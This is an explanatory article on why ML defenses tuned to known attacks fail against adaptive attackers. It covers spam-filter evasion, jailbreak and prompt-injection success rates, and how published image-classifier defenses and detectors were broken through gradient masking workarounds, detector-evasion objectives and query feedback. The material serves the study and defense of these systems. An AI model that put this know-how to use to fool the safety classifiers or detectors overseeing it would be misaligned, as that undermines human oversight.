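# Why defenses tuned to known attacks fail against adaptive attackers

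## What makes an attacker adaptive?

An adaptive attack on a machine-learning system is designed after the system's defense is finalized, using knowledge of how that defense works. The idea comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people make learning systems fail on purpose and how to stop them. Many accounts date the field to 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool the best image-recognition systems of the day. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of this work, traces the field back a further decade, to spam filters. Adaptive attacks matter because they often defeat defenses that looked sound when tested without them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes bypassing 12 published defenses for language models, most of which were originally reported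 to hold attack success close to zero.

### Classifiers, language models and reasoning traces

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate email. Developers train it on labelled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of the examples correctly.

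In a simple spam filter the weights are easy to read. The naive Bayes filter, the standard design of the early 2000s, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it turns up in spam than in legitimate mail, and then adds up the weights:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. Words typical of spam raise the score, and words typical of ordinary mail lower it. In a made-up example, "winner" and "prize" count for +3 each, "agenda" counts for −2, and the threshold is zero. A message with "winner" and "prize" scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" and three other words that count for −2 each, the score drops to −2 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

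Modern image classifiers and language models have millions or billions of weights, and no one can read off a list of useful words or pixels from them. An attacker can instead use the gradient, the direction in which changing the input moves the model's score fastest. If the attacker can compute it, they take a small step in that direction, recompute the gradient, and repeat until the model's answer changes.

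A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or word fragment at a time. In a chatbot, the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the model reads arrive as one stream of text, and only the wording and a few markers show who wrote each part. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. For example, a model asked how many days lie between 3 March and 17 April might first write that March has 31 days, that 28 remain after the 3rd, and that 28 plus 17 is 45. Each new word depends on the text before it, so an error in the trace, such as writing that March has 30 days, can lead to a wrong answer.

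### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "toaster" after an attacker changes every pixel by too little for the eye to notice. Keeping changes small is a convention that suits images, and other settings have other limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of malicious software, where the altered program can look as different as the attacker likes provided it still does its job. Similarly, a spammer can reword a message as long as it still sells the product.

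Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through the text that a language model reads, and people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the restrictions that the developer has set. For example, a user might coax a recipe assistant that is instructed to discuss only cooking into writing a poem about football. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, who hides an instruction in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. A user who asks for a summary of a web page might then get a fixed, silly phrase instead. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, trace the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote.

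A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model or its prompt in advance and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. In a standard example from Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger is a small square of white pixels. An attacker adds doctored pictures to the training data, and the trained classifier then gives the attacker's chosen label, such as "teapot", to any photograph with the white square on it. It classifies all other photographs normally. Backdoors are therefore hard to find, because ordinary testing will rarely include the trigger.

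### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly before an attack and 40 correctly under attack, its standard accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Tekeste and colleagues advise researchers to report both. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. Since nobody can try every permitted change to every input, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attacker may lower it.

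Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The choice between attempts and targets can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and a request counted as a success if any try worked. The second had a single final try. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 98% over 392 tries. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

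They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Meta's Llama 2. Chu and colleagues, who had compiled the requests, reported that 31% of them succeeded on a single try. With up to 50 tries each, at a high randomness setting, 83% did. Different programs judged the two sets of results, so the comparison is rough, but that difference seems unlikely to explain so large a jump. An attack success rate can't be interpreted without the number of tries, the unit of counting and the standard for success.

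### The sender studies the filter

The simplest way to test a defense is with a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks compiled without regard to that defense. For a spam filter, this is an archive of last year's spam. Developers train the filter on part of the archive and test it on the rest, and it usually scores very well. Once the filter is in use, spammers notice that their mail no longer arrives and reword it.

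*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game with explicit gains and losses. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses ten times as much from blocking a legitimate message as from letting a spam through (other runs used harsher penalties). The sender earns 20 points for each spam that arrives and loses 1 point for each word added to it, so the sender will add at most 20 words. The sender knows the filter's weights and starts with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail. The mail came from a linguistics discussion list and included 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams when they were unaltered and all 481 when the sender could add words. When the sender could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

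In those results the filter's robust accuracy on spam is zero. It still makes 2 errors on legitimate mail, as before, so its accuracy over the whole mailbox would be 83%, which looks respectable even though the filter no longer stops any spam.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the trick. It checks whether each innocent-looking message could be a disguised spam, given which changes the sender would find worthwhile, and it missed only 93 spams under the word-adding attack. The result is impressive, but the sender in that test was still aiming at the old filter, a problem that has recurred in the field ever since. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), objected to this and to the assumption that the sender knows everything and plays perfectly. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, the word-adding game never settled.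 Words that senders overused stopped looking innocent, senders dropped them, the words began to look innocent again, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

Lowd and Meek measured how much the sender has to know, using half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They attacked two filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. With both tuned to the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams, so it is clearly the better filter on an ordinary test.

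The crudest attack, adding random dictionary words, backfired because so many spammers had already padded their mail with random words that such words now made a message look more like spam. A sender who understood how the filter worked in general could do far better, without testing it, by adding words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. A sender who could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked did better still. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

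| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter looks like the stronger of the two when the sender guesses which words to add, but it is the weaker one against a sender who tests it, who needs only nine words to get past it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to a few words that the filter treats as very strong signs of legitimate mail, which guessing seldom turns up but testing finds. A weak attack can therefore make the wrong defense look best, as well as making every defense look slightly stronger than it is. The stronger attack takes nearly 69,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 tests could well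 be practical for a sender with ten million messages to deliver, while even 10,000 might be too many to be worthwhile against a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

These senders are adaptive to different degrees. The one who pads messages at random ignores the filter, the one who makes an educated guess uses its general design, and the one who runs tests uses its actual responses. Carlini and colleagues describe adaptive adversaries as adapted to the specific details of the defense. They warn that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, even if those attacks worked well elsewhere, because their makers tuned them against other defenses. Effort alone does not make an attack adaptive, so a million messages from an old archive are still a static attack set.

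### Drift is not an opponent

Mail also changes when nobody is attacking. New products appear, slang changes, and a filter built for one group of users ends up serving another. Statisticians call this distribution shift or concept drift, and it degrades classifiers. Tekeste and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because it involves no adversary. These changes don't depend on the filter, so only some of the new messages happen to land on its weak points, whereas an attacker looks for the weak points and sends everything there. Dalvi and colleagues made the same point about learning methods that track drift, which allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

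They also ran a small test of the difference, applying filters trained on the linguistics list to a collection of job and conference mail mixed with different spam. These filters performed only marginally worse than filters trained on the new collection. Switching mailboxes was probably a larger change than adding 20 words to a message, but it hurt performance far less.

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, and Lowd and Meek found that it also helps against spammers. Padding spam with words from their lists had cut the amount that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After retraining on the padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more. But the lists came from tests of the old filters. Lowd and Meek did not probe the retrained filters for new words,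 so they had, in effect, tested retraining against a static attack set. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining outpaces the search for new words.

Twenty years later, filters are much better, but the contrast remains. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a text-message filter on top of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It caught 910 of 913 fraudulent texts from 2024 that others had collected independently. The drift was mild, since most of these texts were fairly similar to one in the collection used to build the filter, but they were real messages from a new source. The researchers then replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, a change readers cannot see, and the filter's accuracy on a sample of spam fell from 99.0% to 41.3%. The accuracy of Mezo, a commercial filtering app they tested on a phone,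 fell from 89.6% to 41.2%.

Salman and colleagues took the code for the look-alike method ready-made from earlier research and did not tailor it to these filters, so a sender who studied one particular filter might well do more damage. They also tried the obvious fix of adding attacked messages to the training data and retraining. The retrained filter held up well against new misspellings of the kinds it had seen, but when the training data included no look-alike letters, much of its weakness to them remained.

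## Why can a defense stop every known attack and still fail?

A static attack set measures a model's error rate on existing attacks. But an attacker needs only one permitted change to a given input that makes the model err. A model can therefore have a very low error rate on the attack set even when such a change exists for every input.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let L be the loss, which in its simplest form is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let Q be the collection of stored attacks. Let S be the set of all changes that the threat model allows, where a threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two quantities are then:

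average loss = average over inputs x of ( average over attacks a in Q of L(a(x)) )

worst-case loss = average over inputs x of ( maximum over changes δ in S of L(x + δ) )

If the stored attacks all stay within S, the average loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be much lower. Suppose that every photograph has one permitted alteration that causes an error, and that no stored attack produces it. The average loss is then 0 and the worst-case loss is 1. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example with random testing. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who can work out where the failure lies needs only one try.

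A defense's average error rate over a list of known attacks limits how often an attacker can succeed using that list, but it sets no limit for attacks outside the list. If the average weights n attacks equally, each input on which at least one attack succeeds adds at least 1/n of an error to the average. The worst-case error rate, where the attacker picks the best listed attack for each input, is therefore at most n times the average. For example, if ten attacks average 2% error, an attacker choosing among them can succeed on at most 20% of inputs.

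Average accuracy across the known attacks can overstate how well a defense holds up against those same attacks. Suppose three attacks each make the model misclassify a different 30 of 100 photographs. Robust accuracy is 70% against each attack, so the average is also 70%. But an attacker who tries all three on every photograph succeeds on 90 of them, which leaves accuracy at 10%. If the three attacks had worked on the same 30 photographs, accuracy against this attacker would have been 70%, with the same average.

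Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured both quantities on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. One attack changes every pixel slightly, and the other rotates or shifts the picture. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Attacks used in training | Average over the two attacks | Worse attack on each picture |
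|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes only | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, on every picture | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Whichever raises the loss more | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The first two models look about equally good on average, but one of them has no robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose the attack for each picture. For the other two models, accuracy against such an attacker is much closer to the average, because most pictures that resist one attack also resist the other. The example with three attacks is therefore an extreme case, and how close a real defense comes to it depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same pictures.

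### A hundred blind attempts

Repeated attempts widen the gap further, by the same arithmetic as for the jailbreak method with 392 tries. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the failures.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak and saw the same effect as Chouldechova and colleagues. A language model that graded the answers counted no successes when each request was tried once, but at least one success for half of the requests when each was tried 100 times. The researchers had not checked the grader's accuracy, so the 50% is rough.

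The calculation assumes the same chance of success on every target, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections got past Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are probably lower because the easy targets fall early and leave the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance that a single target survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many targets can fall much more slowly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026)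 uses a model in which the share of targets that survive N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α is small if many targets are nearly immune. With α = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the number of survivors.

### Four causes

The arithmetic shows how a defense can have a good average and a bad worst case. This happens often with real defenses, for at least four reasons.

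Defenses often learn surface features of the attacks in their training data, because any regularity those examples share can help lower the training loss. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the gradient once and moves each pixel by the full permitted amount. The classifier labelled 85.18% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% under a stronger attack that took 50 small steps within the same limit on each pixel. Wong and colleagues suggest that the training attacks were too uniform, because they moved each pixel by the maximum or not at all and so gave the model no examples in between. Starting each training attack from a random point within the limit raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, in about the same training time. When they doubled the step size, which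 pushed the pixels back to the limit, robust accuracy fell to 0.00% again.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how suddenly this collapse happens. Around the thirteenth pass through the training data, accuracy under the one-step attack jumps and accuracy under a ten-step attack plunges. Both changes also appear on test pictures the model has never seen. Holding back some data, the usual safeguard, would therefore not reveal the failure, because the model generalizes well to new pictures and fails only on a new attack.

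A defense can also hide the signal that guides an attacker's search without removing any errors, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier's score stays flat as one pixel gets brighter, then drops sharply after five levels. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never reaches the error five levels away. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish defenses that mask gradients by design from models that learn to do so during training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse under one-step training to learned masking, so this cause and the previous one can be the same event. Whether the masking is designed or learned, the attack fails, and the tester may conclude that there were no errors to find. An attacker who knows about the masking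 can approximate the missing gradient or try many inputs and observe the outputs.

Adding a detector leaves the same problem in place, because the detector is itself a model that an attacker can fool. Without one, the attacker looks for an input on which the main model errs. With one, the attacker looks for an input on which the main model errs and the detector's suspicion score stays below its threshold. Both conditions can go into a single search, for example by maximizing

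L(x + δ) − λ · D(x + δ)

where D is the detector's score and λ sets how much weight evasion gets. The extra condition makes the search harder, sometimes much harder. But a detector that catches 99% of stored attacks has shown only that it recognizes attacks whose makers weren't trying to avoid it. Nasr and colleagues found that prompt-injection detectors share the weaknesses of other neural networks and that stacking several of them didn't fix the problem. The defender can lower the threshold, but only by flagging more harmless inputs.

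The remaining cause is feedback, which a static test does not give the attacker. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. A filter's confidence score helps an attacker in a similar way, and an attacker can learn something even from a plain "blocked", as Lowd and Meek's spammers did. In the attacks on detectors by Nasr and colleagues, the search program received both the detector's score and its verdict after every attempt. The 63% calculated earlier assumes the attacker gets no feedback.

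### Attacks computed during training

Training on stored attacks lowers the average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to lower the worst-case loss directly. With θ for the model's weights and y for the correct label, their objective is:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of ( maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

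The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging permitted change. The outer minimum is the defender's, finding weights for which even that change does little damage. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Take a photograph of a cat, and let S allow each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

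1. The procedure picks a random change within the limit. A pixel with brightness 100 might start at 97.
2. Using the model's current weights, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The pixel goes to 99.
3. It does this seven times in all and pulls back any pixel that leaves the permitted range. If the direction never changes, the pixel climbs to 107 and then stops at 108.
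4. It computes a second gradient, this time with respect to the weights, and adjusts them so that the model is more likely to label the altered picture "cat".
5. It discards the altered picture. The next time this photograph comes up, the procedure attacks it afresh, using the weights as they are by then.

The last step separates adversarial training from training on stored attacks, because every update to the weights changes the next attack. A stored attack exploits the weak points of whichever model its maker was attacking, and it stays the same when training moves those weak points.

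The procedure only approximates the objective, since seven steps may not find the worst change. If the loss were small for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed, but a small loss on the changes the search found is weaker evidence. To see how much the search might be missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not do much better. The restarts could still have missed an isolated weak point that gradients don't lead to.

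Their CIFAR-10 model labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. That is far from secure, but the result held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense a year later and found no sign of masked gradients. The training attack doesn't have to be strong. Wong and colleagues trained a model with a one-step attack, using a random start and a slightly longer step, and it reached 46.06% accuracy under attack. Training seems to work when the attacks are computed against the model's current weights and cover the whole of S.

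The protection does not extend beyond S. Mądry and colleagues trained another model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its accuracy dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. Accuracy can fall even further under a different kind of change. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, the model trained on pixel changes kept 71.0% robust accuracy against them but only about 9% against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that protection also fails to carry over between attacks on software that detects malicious programs. Training against MalGuise, an attack that searches for ways to disguise a program, gave no robustness to a gradient attack, and training against the gradient attack gave no consistent robustness to MalGuise.

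### Do varied training attacks generalize?

One could object that these models were trained on too few kinds of attack. People who learn to recognize many frauds get better at spotting new ones, and a model trained on enough varied attacks might do the same.

Training on both kinds of attack raised the worst-case accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 model from 8.7% to more than 65%, though the model usually scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower than separate models that each face one attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a simple artificial task, where the inputs have one strong clue to the right label and many weak ones. An attacker who may change everything slightly can overturn all the weak clues but not the strong one, and an attacker who may change one thing a lot can do the reverse. At the paper's chosen attack sizes, no classifier has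 an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than ignoring the input. The trade-off is evidently less severe for real pictures.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that neither training on every attack nor training on the most damaging one reliably minimizes the worst case. Robustness can also drop when an attacker combines attacks the model was trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained their best MNIST model on pixel changes and on rotations or shifts, but not on mixtures of the two. It kept 83.8% robust accuracy when the attacker could choose either type, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

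The best evidence for the objection comes from language models. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. They extracted 16,901 "skills", such as posing as an academic, from 32 papers and condensed them to about 397. Skills from attacks that appeared after August 15, 2024 could mostly be described as combinations of five to seven earlier ones, and new attacks added less and less as the collection grew. Their training method therefore uses varied combinations of skills, which directly addresses the mixture problem. On two small open models, it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks not included in the training. The gains depended on covering many skills and combining several in one prompt.

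*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) provides similar evidence for detectors. A detector trained on two families of image attack caught 98% to 100% of the altered pictures from four other families. An older method caught only 51% of the pictures from one of those families, so an easy test doesn't fully explain the result.

Both results show real generalization, which is useful against attackers who reuse published methods. But the later jailbreaks were designed before the new training method existed, and the four image attacks were built to fool classifiers, not this detector. Varied training should help when new attacks draw on the same techniques as the old ones and nobody has designed them around the defense. An adaptive attacker can look for the skill or combination that the training left out. If the defender can define the full set of permitted changes and search it during training,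 as Mądry and colleagues did, there is better reason to expect the defense to generalize to other attacks within that set.

A defense that seems to resist attacks outside the set it was trained on may only be masking its gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel. Based on tests with gradient attacks, they reported that it also resisted attacks with a limit on the total change to a picture. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model of the same design in the same way and found that its first layer ignored any pixel below a certain brightness. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so small changes to those pixels had no effect and the gradient there was zero. Attacks that didn't use gradients made a few pixels bright enough to register, and robust accuracy under a limit on total change fell to 11.3%.

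## How were published defenses for image classifiers broken?

The digit classifier that Tramèr and Boneh examined had accidentally learned to mask its gradients. Defensive distillation, one of the most promising early defenses for image classifiers, deliberately shrank a classifier's gradients, and its inventors said this was why it worked. Two researchers broke it within a year. Many cleverer defenses have since failed for similar reasons, including several that their inventors had tried to break.

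### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from the way a classifier expresses confidence. The network computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The defense has four steps:

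1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training picture. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% "7" and 40% "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain information about which digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on them to change its answers less when a picture changes slightly.

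To test this, they took 100 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to turn each picture into all nine wrong labels, changing at most 112 pixels. They used an attack that some of them had published earlier. On MNIST, it reached 95.89% of the 900 targets on an ordinary network and 0.45% on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also found that 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures had an average gradient below 10^−40 in an ordinary network, compared with 7,908 in a distilled one. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

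That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the gradients had vanished. During training, the formula divides every score by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the scores as large as before. Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture a score of 5 for "7" and 0 for "1". The probability of "1" is about 0.7%, and it changes when a pixel changes. If the distilled network's scores are 500 and 0, the probability is about 10^−217. The usual number format can't hold anything smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer stores a zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

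An attacker who knows this can divide the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. That change and two smaller ones raised the attack's success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%, with fewer than 5% of the pixels altered on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison is slightly unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

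A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that succeeded on every picture, against both distilled and ordinary networks. One of them looks for the smallest total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Distillation raised the average change this attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. As Carlini and Wagner raised the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the older attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the change the new attack needed stayed about the same (the correlation was −0.05). They also found pictures that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and many of these fooled the distilled network as well, so an attacker could do without the distilled network's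 gradients.

Papernot and colleagues saw two attacks fail, but both failed because of the same vanishing gradient, so the second test added little to the first. The fast gradient sign method still fails on distilled networks after the attacker divides the scores, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### Ten detectors

Since no defense could reliably label altered pictures correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one with white-box access to it, and one who knows its design but has to train a copy on other data.

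One detector is a digit classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial", which it is trained to assign to attacked pictures. It caught 98.5% of the pictures from the unaware attacker. But a white-box attacker can run the same attack on the eleven-label network and aim for one of the ten digits, since a picture labelled as a digit isn't labelled "adversarial". This attack succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than before. When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined its score with the classifier's scores into one eleven-label classifier and attacked that.

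Hiding the weights didn't help much either. When the attacker trained a copy of the eleven-label network on half of the data and used it to attack a network trained on the other half, 98% of the attacks carried over. That matches the rate with no detector, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger.

The table gives the average total change that a white-box attacker needed for four of the detectors.

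| Detector | Pictures | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Comparison with the inner features of training pictures | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

On MNIST, the last of these forced attackers to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because it rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

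Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. Their inventors had tested them on older, weaker attacks. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of pictures from those attacks. When an attacker unaware of the detector used a stronger method, it caught only 81% and also flagged 28% of normal pictures.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which breaks a picture into patterns ordered by how much they vary across a collection. It flagged pictures that relied unusually heavily on the least important patterns. Altered MNIST digits did rely on them more, but Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders. Border pixels in MNIST are almost always pure black, so the least important patterns consist mostly of those pixels, and standard attacks had brightened them slightly. An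 attacker could evade the detector by leaving the borders alone. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, altered and unaltered pictures showed no difference on this measure.

Some defenses took more than one try to break. One detector switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification 30 times and flags any picture whose answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the pictures. Their formula used the network's probabilities, whose gradients vary by several orders of magnitude. They then evaded the detector with a different formula. If the detector's inventors had run only the first attack, they could truthfully have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

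### Three ways to hide a gradient

By 2018 most researchers tested new defenses against strong gradient attacks, and some new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, but without a mathematical proof. Seven masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. They sorted the masking into three kinds.

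Shattered gradients come from a step in the calculation that has no useful slope. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture, in order to wipe out small changes. Brightening a pixel from 100 to 101 leaves the rounded value at 96, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker runs the real defense, rounding included, on the forward pass from the picture to the answer. On the backward pass, which carries the gradient from the answer back to the pixels, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that does nearly the same thing. A rounded picture still looks much like the original, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. If g is the rounding and f the classifier, then:

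gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still succeeds. Athalye and colleagues call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Making the same substitution on the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all, because the attack then targets a different model.

They used this technique on thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. On a ten-level scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had built a special attack for this format and reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. Under the new attack, these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less secure,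 probably because the training used the inventors' own weak attack.

Their paper already contained a sign that its white-box attack was too weak. Altered pictures made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access to the defended model, cut it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can always use pictures made for another model, so a well-designed white-box attack should be at least as effective as those pictures.

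Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify a picture. One such defense enlarges each picture to a random size and pads the edges at random. An attacker who computes the gradient for one size and position gets a change that may fail at the next. The remedy, called Expectation over Transformation, is to average the gradient over many random draws t₁ to t_k at every step:

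gradient ≈ (1/k) × Σ gradient of f(t_i(x))

The defense's inventors had attacked only a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over newly drawn random sizes and positions, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Another defense randomly switches off parts of the network. Its inventors had tested only single-step attacks, and an attack that averaged ten random draws at each step was enough to break it.

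Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks to less than 10^−30 of its original size, and if each stage multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10^17. PixelDefend, which repairs each picture with an image-generating model before classifying it, has this problem. Its inventors had considered an attack through the whole system but dismissed it as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues replaced the long calculation with a substitute on the backward pass.

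The table compares the robust accuracy that the inventors reported with the accuracy under the new attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Defense | Pictures | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from fragments of clean ones, and similar repairs | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
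| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

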